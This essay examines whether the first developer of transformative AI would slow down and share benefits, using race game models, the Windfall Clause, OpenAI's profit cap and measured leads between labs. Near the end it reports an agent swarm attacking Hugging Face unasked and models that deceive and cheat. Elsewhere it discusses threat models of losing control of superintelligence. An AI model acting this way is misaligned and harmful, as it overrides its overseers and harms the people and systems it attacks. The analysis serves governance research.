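# Racing or restraint: would the first developer of a transformative technology slow down and share the benefits?

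## What a cooperative first developer would do

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy or the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When several companies or states are trying to build one, the leader is whichever is ahead at a given moment, and the others are followers. The natural measure of the leader's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A leader can race, which means developing as fast as possible and doing less safety work than it would choose if it had no rivals, or it can use part of its lead to be careful and still finish first. Philosophers, economists and, lately, the developers themselves have asked which a leader would choose, and whether it would afterwards share the benefits. They have asked mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), though the reasoning applies to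 any technology whose first owner may gain great power.

### The best case

In the hopeful story, a project whose members take the dangers seriously gets some months or years ahead of everyone else. When its system nears the point where a mistake would be disastrous, the project either pauses, adding no capability for a time, or paces itself, holding development to a speed that safety work can match. It uses the time to check whether the system does what its designers intend and to fix it where it doesn't. It deploys the system later than it could have, then gives other people a share of the wealth, access or control that the technology brings. Nobody in this story has to value slowness for its own sake. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, defines slowing down to include halting a kind of work until there is strong confidence in its safety, which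 for some systems might mean halting forever.

An example in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) shows why the lead matters so much. Suppose that part of the mechanism for controlling an advanced AI can't be invented or installed until the rest of the system exists, and that this part takes six months. A developer with a nine-month lead could do the work and still deploy first, but one with a two-month lead would lose its lead by doing so. If the pool of competitors is large, Bostrom expects at least one of them to be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. A long enough lead would also let a developer use a safe system that performs worse than an unsafe one, perhaps running a hundred times slower, until better methods of control remove the handicap.

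The story consists of three claims: that the leader can slow down without losing its lead, that it will want to, and that it will share the benefits afterwards. Any of them can be false while the others are true.

Whether the leader can safely slow down depends as much on its followers as on the leader itself, and its lead may be shorter than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. The companies are commonly thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security. If a rival can copy the leader's system overnight, the leader does not have months in which it can safely slow down.

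A developer that is years ahead may still hurry because it thinks the danger is small, wants the revenue, or wants to make sure it wins. Quartz read a long essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as arguing that the prize is too attractive for anyone to trust the people in the race to slow it down. But a developer need not be generous to want to slow down. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm that cares only about profit goes beyond what is safe by an amount it chooses, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

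Sharing the benefits is separate from being cautious, because a project could take great care to avoid accidents and still keep all the gains for itself, while a reckless one could share them generously.

### What the first developer may win, and what everyone may lose

Being first matters most if it brings a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, as superiority "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". The usual route to such an advantage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Whoever controls AGI could automate most labour, including research, which would bring economic and technical superiority, and then military superiority. A developer in that position could take all the time it liked, which supports the hope that it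 would slow down, but the same advantage makes coming second frightening.

There are good reasons to doubt that a narrow win would bring such an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide AI progress into capability levels and point out that an actor at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for such an advantage. The jump in military capability must be very fast, since otherwise other states keep pace or intervene in time, and it must undermine nuclear deterrence. If these conditions fail, a careful leader loses less by being overtaken, so caution is less risky. But the doubts do not only support the hopeful view, because such a leader also has no means of holding back a careless follower once its own system is finished.

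A large lead can also give the first developer more reason to race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, should run, but two runners who both start at mile zero should agree to cancel the race. Some races also have what Goldstein and Salib call momentum, meaning that each further step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the side already winning has the most reason to push on. In such a race, the long lead that lets a developer pause without being overtaken also gives it the most to gain from speed. But the footrace leaves out the risk that running itself kills both runners, which is the leader's main reason to slow down.

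The most feared AI accident is loss of control, in which developers can no longer constrain a system that acts in ways they did not intend. Katzke and Futerman observe that the danger grows with the prize. If a system could overwhelm the armed forces of great powers, losing control of it would threaten everyone, including the state that built it. So developers always gain something from their own safety work. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), argues against a careless reading of the book that competition should lead to less safety than people would like, rather than none, because winning is worthless if the winner's world is destroyed.

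However, because an accident harms everyone, a rival's accident can ruin even a careful team. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, even though it risks human extinction. If an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, the United States would wait, even if its values stayed the same.

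### Two games

Game theory can model this situation with two simple games. In both, A and B each choose between caution and racing, and the numbers show how good the result is for each, with A's number first. The numbers in the prisoner's dilemma below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to represent a view they argue against, that racing to AGI serves a state's own interest.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is cautious | B races |
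|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being cautious. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, is for both to race. Each then gets 2, whereas each would get 3 if both were cautious.

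Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of the race make it a different game, which they call a trust dilemma and which also goes by the name of assurance game. (Their printed table agrees with their text only if one reads the column player's number first. With A's number first it becomes the following.)

| Assurance game | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
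| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by being cautious if B is cautious, and by racing if B races. There are two Nash equilibria, one with both sides cautious and one with both racing, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, A should be cautious if it thinks the chance that B will be cautious is greater than one in nine. If mutual caution were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be greater than one in two. So even players who sincerely prefer restraint can end up racing because they mistrust each other, but the worse they think a race would be, the less trust they need to be cautious.

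The two games differ in whether a developer would still race if it knew that its rival was being careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to change the answer by revising the prisoner's dilemma in steps. They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risks of a race, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 to reflect doubts about the decisive advantage. This makes mutual caution an equilibrium, but a weak one, because racing does exactly as well as caution against a cautious rival and better against a racing one. A player who is at all unsure of the other therefore still has reason to race. The game becomes a real assurance game only if, as Katzke and Futerman believe, winning such a race alone would be worse than not having raced.

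Whether mutual racing is a mistake depends on how dangerous it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which, leaving disaster aside, two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each over the whole race, and two who always play safe earn 59 each. Without the risk of disaster, there is no dilemma and both should go fast. But unsafe play builds up a probability p of losing everything, which cuts the expected earnings from 68 to 68 × (1 − p). Once p passes 9/68, or about 13 percent, both players would have done better to play safe, even though the unsafe move still earns more in every round. In that game, disaster strikes only the player who ran the risk. If either player's disaster ruined both, and the two risks were independent, the threshold would be about 7 percent.

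### Promises and inspection

In the prisoner's dilemma, promises alone don't prevent racing. Even if B believes A's promise to be careful, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its own promise. Inspection alone doesn't help either, because B would race even after confirming that A was being careful. A penalty can change B's choice. Suppose that anyone who races loses an amount f. If f is greater than 1, caution is the better response to a cautious rival, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. If f is greater than 2, caution is better whatever the rival does. (Between 1 and 2, the game is an assurance game.) Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish in this way between verification, which supplies information, and enforcement, which changes payoffs. Enforcement still needs verification, because if only one cheat in four is caught, a penalty of 4 lowers the expected payoff from racing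 by only 1.

In the assurance game, the players mainly lack information. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which A binds itself to be cautious if B is. If B believes the commitment, B's best reply is caution, and no penalty is needed. A bare announcement is weaker, because a team that secretly means to race also has reason to promise caution. In the table, that team gets 2 if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival races. The rival can use inspection, but not promises, to tell an honest team from a lying one.

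### From *Superintelligence* to the debate of 2026

Bostrom discussed the problem in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises him, several projects close to success may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration would slow progress, spread ideas about safety and make the outcome more equal. The best time to begin is early, while nobody knows who stands to gain, but few people think the matter important then. For that stage he proposed a "common good principle", by which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments the guide includes, doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as this implies, since customers may reward careful firms. Bostrom also built a small formal model of the race with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

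By 2026 the companies were arguing about this in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making a similar argument about countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

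Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone would be safer slowing down together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but both conditions also hold in an assurance game. Neither the petition nor Bessent's remark settles whether a company or state would slow down too if it could see that its rivals really had. The answer determines whether inspection would be enough or an agreement would also need penalties.

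Evidence on the three claims comes from several places. Some of it consists of arguments and formal models about what a leader should or would do, given assumptions about the prize and the danger. Experiments and role-play exercises put people in a leader's position, with little at stake. The atomic bomb and recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists splice together from different organisms) are full-scale precedents from other technologies. AI developers have made written promises about slowing down, and some of their conduct in 2026 can be compared with those promises. For example, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided to put off training its next model from November to January. Finally, there are proposals for slowing down together, which have to specify who would inspect whom and what a cheater would lose.

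## Whether a winner would share the benefits

A company or state that won such a race might become so rich that it could give away half of its gains and hardly notice. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of money. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) infers from this that moving money from rich to poor can raise total welfare. The same principle gives the racers a selfish reason to share, because a guaranteed part of vast gains may be worth more to each of them than a chance at all of them.

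### A sure half or a gamble for everything

Suppose two rivals can either split the gains equally or race, each with an even chance of winning. The winner gets everything, which counts as 1, and the loser gets a thousandth of that. Whether a rival should prefer the split depends on its utility function, which describes how much it values each amount of wealth. Economists often use the logarithm, where every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Splitting then has a utility of ln 0.5 = −0.69. Winning has a utility of ln 1 = 0 and losing has a utility of ln 0.001 = −6.91, so racing averages −3.45. (The minus signs don't matter, because only the differences between utilities do.) The split is therefore far better for a rival with these preferences. It would even take a guaranteed 3.2 percent of the gains over an even chance of winning the race, and would reject an equal split only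 if it thought its chance of winning was above about 90 percent.

With linear utility, where twice as much wealth is always worth twice as much, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5005, and the split is worth 0.5. The difference is so small that if the gamble carried an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything in a disaster, the split would be worth more.

The argument fails for an actor who wants rank or total control. If half the power in the world is worth only 0.1 to such an actor, because half falls short of domination, the gamble is worth five times as much as the split. If it considers a disaster no worse than losing, it will race as long as the risk of disaster is below 80 percent. Two companies that want money are therefore much better candidates for a split than two states that each fear being dominated.

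The calculation also applies only before the race is over. A winner that already has everything gets a utility of 0 from keeping it all and −0.69 from keeping half, so a selfish winner will keep it all. Because of diminishing returns, giving half away would lose the winner only 10 percent of its gain in utility, but that is still a loss. The winner will share only if it wants to, or if something still holds it to an earlier promise.

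### Promising early

Bostrom's common good principle is a promise of this kind. As worded in *Superintelligence 28*, it requires development for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The Future of Life Institute (2018) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene on a similar principle. Greene points out that some person, company or nation will have advanced AI first. He wants people to agree, before they know who that will be, that advanced AI is "not a private good".

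The timing of an agreement matters, as the 90 percent figure above shows. While nobody is a clear favourite, every rival with diminishing returns gains from agreeing to share. But a rival that is almost certain to win no longer has a selfish reason to sign. The principle's weakness is that it doesn't specify how much a winner owes, to whom, or who decides, so a winner could break it and deny having done so.

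### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is an attempt to put numbers on the promise to share the benefits. A company that signs it agrees to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. According to a text in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the clause extends an economic idea from *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe and colleagues compare profits before income tax with gross world product, the yearly output of the world economy, and treat roughly 1 percent of it as the threshold for a windfall. Their illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax, so each rate of giving applies only to the profits inside its bracket.

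| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% |
| 1 to 10% | 20% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% |

A company with profits of 2 percent of gross world product would owe 0.209 percent of gross world product, or about a tenth of its profits. No company seems ever to have reached the third bracket. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco was then in the second bracket.

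Only companies that signed would pay, and their shareholders would bear most of the cost. The money would go to a separate distributor, which could spend it anywhere in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be more legitimate and harder to avoid, but governments spend taxes mostly on their own citizens, and most countries will not be home to a winner.

A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is remote. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion a year. If, in 2019, the company had a 1 percent chance of this and discounted the future at 10 percent a year, the promise would have had an expected cost of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (O'Keefe and colleagues multiply by 0.9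 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion.) But the cost rises steeply as the windfall comes nearer. By their method, a company that saw a 20 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years would face an expected cost of about $340 billion. They too warn that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign.

In return, the company might get goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection against governments that would otherwise tax it heavily or seize its assets. For example, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that it worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor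 declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company was willing to share while a government could still take its mine away, but the winner of an AI race may not face that threat.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) presents a formal model in which firms gain from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. They rarely wish to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. However, a firm that has already beaten its rivals has more reason to break its promise than one that has only learned how capable they are.

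Whether a court would enforce the promise depends partly on company law. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, directors may give to charity if the gift is reasonable, and judges use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. A windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should look at the expected cost on the day the company signed. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay when he got them. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities. A well-drafted contract could cover subsidiaries, so that a company couldn't avoid paying by moving profits between them.

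The company's power is a harder problem for the Clause than company law is. A company that owed a large sum under the Clause would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could find loopholes, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might work against a company that is merely very rich, but no court could force payment from a winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

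### Sharing discoveries to stop a race

A promise doesn't need a court to enforce it if the leader would immediately lose something by breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a model in which the leader shares because the follower can still hurt it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

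In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery and a separate chance of causing a failure that harms both states. Each discovery has the same chance of completing transformative AI, so neither state knows how far away it is. The state that completes it gains in every later period, and the other loses. Until then, a state gets the full value of knowledge that only it has, and half the value of knowledge that both have. When the leader shares a discovery, it therefore loses exactly what the follower gains. But sharing also means the follower doesn't have to do that research, and using the discovery brings no new risk of failure because the leader has already tried it out.

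Under the bargain, the follower stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the follower does any research, both go back to racing permanently. If both keep to the bargain, the leader is sure to finish first, the follower gets knowledge without doing the research, and both face failures from one research programme instead of two.

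Whether the leader and the follower both prefer this bargain to a race depends on the gap between them. In one worked example, each period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of completing the technology. The payoff is 1 in each later period for winning and −4 for losing. The bargain holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather race, because it could well win. With a gap of three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, because the follower probably won't catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If the payoff for losing is only −1, the bargain fails at every gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier.

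If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up on its own, so the leader doesn't need to share anything. If they are worth a great deal, both race however far apart they are. The Goldilocks effect appears between these extremes, when discoveries come quickly but each is unlikely to be the last.

Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to the leader to make its threat to resume racing believable. If the leader pays cash instead, its advantage grows, and it can stop paying once the follower is too far behind to catch up. A follower that foresees this will resume racing before then, so the leader will stop paying even earlier, and the deal never begins. For some values of the model's parameters, however, only cash works. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the bargain holds even though the leader can't see whether the follower is secretly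 doing research, and others in which it holds even though the follower can't see what the leader has discovered.

This is a good answer to the worry that a leader will break its word, but only while the race lasts. The game ends when one state completes the technology. The leader keeps that last discovery, and the follower, which can no longer threaten the leader, is worse off in every later period because it lost. So the model gives a leader reason to share knowledge during the race, but not to share the finished technology. It also has only two players, leaves out war and sabotage, and doesn't let either state choose between careful and hasty research. In practice, somebody would have to measure how much knowledge the leader had handed over.

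Sharing knowledge may also arm a rival. Stafford and Trager take as their precedent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a promise of civilian nuclear technology. The United States had been offering this technology since its Atoms for Peace programme. Some studies they cite found that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these also found that states that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but protection by nuclear-armed allies probably explains part of that gap.

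The danger could be greater with AI. Inspectors can to some extent tell a reactor from a bomb programme, but in the model ordinary discoveries are themselves steps towards the transformative one, so each one the leader shares brings the follower closer to the goal, even if the gap between them stays the same. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could instead let the follower use its systems without revealing how they work. That would be safer, but it would probably have the same weakness as cash, because the leader could cut off access at any time.

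### Sharing money without sharing control

A winner could pay everything it had promised and still keep sole control of the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their Windfall Clause distributes profits but not control. Even if the winner paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes. The 2023 paper *Democratising AI* likewise treats profit-sharing as only one of several things people mean by making AI democratic.

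A fund that bought shares in AI companies and let everyone vote on how to use them would go further. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that such a fund could buy enough, because the shares would be extremely expensive and boards commonly have defences that stop any single buyer at 10 or 15 percent. They mostly defer the objection about control, arguing that sharing the money is worthwhile anyway. That is reasonable if people mainly fear poverty, but a payment won't give a rival that fears domination much reason to stop racing.

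### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI, it would stop competing with that project and assist it instead. It also capped the profits it would pay out. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm in which investors and employees would get returns only up to a cap. It wrote that anything beyond the cap would be "owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity".

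OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. If the investment earned $10 billion, the other $9 billion would go to the nonprofit. According to company terms quoted in an online post, *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged that change.

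OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though its own documents show this only indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all equity holders now have the same type of ordinary stock, which "participates proportionally" in the company's success. That rules out a cap, but neither this page nor *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement by board chair Taylor (2025), mentions that there used to be one. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* explicitly reported the removal, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital.

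The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation will get more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. It plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

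Whether the public lost by the exchange depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, the nonprofit was entitled to whatever remained after investors reached their limits, which might have been nothing or almost everything. It now owns about a quarter of the company, however well the company does. The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI is moderately successful and probably much worse off if profits are enormous, which is the case the cap was meant for. A quarter is still a large share by the standard of the Windfall Clause, whose illustrative brackets would take 26 percent of a company's profits only once those profits passed about 13 percent of gross world product.

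OpenAI dropped its profit cap while it was still competing, whereas sceptics worry that a developer will break its promise to share the benefits after it wins. Money was part of the reason. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion but, eWeek reported, could have reduced that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer companies that had made no such promise.

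The promise was also easy to change because the nonprofit that was entitled to the excess profits also controlled the company. The nonprofit's board approved the new terms unanimously, and all but one of its directors were to sit on the company's board too. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained changes during nearly a year of talks. But the people who might have benefited from the excess had no enforceable contract, whereas under the Windfall Clause an outside distributor would have one and could refuse to give it up.

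The Foundation kept formal control of the company after the restructuring. It still appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, a power that the Windfall Clause would not give to anyone outside the company. But the Foundation's eight directors hold that power, and one of them is Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

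## Whether a leader should slow down: the arguments

If the winner of a race takes nearly everything, a developer that finishes nine months ahead of its rival gains hardly more than one that finishes one month ahead. The other eight months are useful for little except making the system safer, and a leader that races to the end loses the chance to use them that way.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that such time is now more useful. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying dangerous AI with that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can examine those faults directly. Amodei, whose company Anthropic is one of the leading AI developers, gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up AI development, and in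 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

A leader that accepts all this still has to decide how much of its lead to use for safety work. Suppose that deploying at once gives it a 95 percent chance of being first and a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster, while waiting four months lowers those figures to 90 percent and 15 percent. Even a leader that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster should then wait, because waiting raises its chance of a good result from 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent to 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent. But if waiting cut its chance of being first to 85 percent, its chance of a good result would fall to about 72 percent, and it should deploy at once. So the case for slowing down depends on how long the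 lead is and how much time the safety work needs.

### How long the leads are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models, because its newer model sometimes takes the lead from its older one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o3-pro comes directly after OpenAI's o3. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely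 more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

US developers' lead over Chinese developers is longer, and several groups have measured it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes an assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes one by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a more recent estimate by Epoch AI. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the gap between closed and open models also matters. *How far behind are open models?* measures that gap on 17 benchmarks, some with published questions and others with private ones.

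| What is compared | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Leading US models and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, in The Decoder | about 8 months |
| Closed frontier models and leading Chinese open-weight models, 2026 | AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and China's GLM 5.3 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months |
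| US and Chinese models, November 2026 | Amodei, in WPXI | rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Closed and open-weight models since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Closed and open models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Closed and open models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |

The groups disagree more about how the gap between the US and China is changing than about its size. CAISI found it widening, the index from the company Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady, and the AI Security Institute found that it had narrowed from the six to ten months it had been for most of 2025. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap might grow to nine months, because the US had tightened chip controls and American companies had made it harder to distil their models (train new models on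 their outputs).

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the other figures. But Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

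Most of these figures give the age of the best American or closed model that a follower can now match. A leader needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which can be quite different. Epoch AI puts the gap between closed and open models at four months, or 8 points on its index. If open developers improve at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures at the frontier, they will need about seven months to gain 8 points. Followers with little computing power may need longer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower that can steal or distil the leader's model would need much less time.

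### How much time safety needs

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used that time to work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that is far too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

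Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. Amodei is estimating how long it would take to reduce the risk greatly, and Lifland is estimating how long it would take to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If the risk fell from 20 percent to 5 percent in a year or two, Amodei would be right, but Lifland could still reasonably refuse to go ahead. They also disagree about the research itself. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Lifland doubts that developers are a year or two from knowing how to do that.

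Neither amount of time fits inside the measured leads. With a lead of 6 to 12 months over China, American developers could provide the lower end of Amodei's range at best, and only by using up the whole lead. A single American company could provide much less, since other American companies are only weeks or months behind it. Amodei accepts this limit. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants the American companies to coordinate, and the US to keep its lead as large as possible and seek an agreement with China.

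Lifland's advice is closer to this than the dispute about years suggests. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would restart and go "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So without an agreement, both of them think the US can slow down only as much as its lead allows, and both want it to use a good part of that lead. The short leads are a reason to seek an agreement, but they don't show that a leader should use none of its lead.

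### The case for speed

If the technology would save lives, delaying it means more people die. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument quantitative in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which here is ordinary ageing and disease. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the effects on people who already exist.

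In the simplest case, people can expect to live about 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, and medicine then keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400 more years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below about 97 percent. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk, since the calculation leaves out, among other things, the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Even if the value of a life grew only with the square root of its length, though, the threshold would still be 83 percent.

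The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, but a leader considering a slowdown is choosing between launching now and launching later. Roughly 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If the risk of disaster today is 20 percent, then on the simple model a one-year delay is worth it for people now alive if it brings the risk below about 19.4 percent. For a ten-year delay, the threshold is about 14 percent. These are small reductions if safety research works at all. Even someone who accepts Bostrom's starting point could therefore want a leader to wait for years, provided the risk kept falling.

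Bostrom's own conclusion depends on when the risk falls fastest. For many settings of his more detailed models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal point of view, which aims to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but set that aside, according to a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. On that view, the harm of a disaster would include the loss of all future generations, so a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the same delay.

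Another argument for speed is that a less careful rival might finish first. If a leader slows down by more than its lead, a rival builds the system at almost the same date with less safety work, and the leader's caution has made things worse. This is a good reason not to give up first place, but it doesn't justify hurrying while first place is secure, and it doesn't always justify hurrying when first place is in doubt. In the example above where waiting cuts the leader's chance of being first to 85 percent, a leader that only wants to avoid disaster, and doesn't mind who wins, should still wait unless the rival's system has more than a 62.5 percent chance of causing one.

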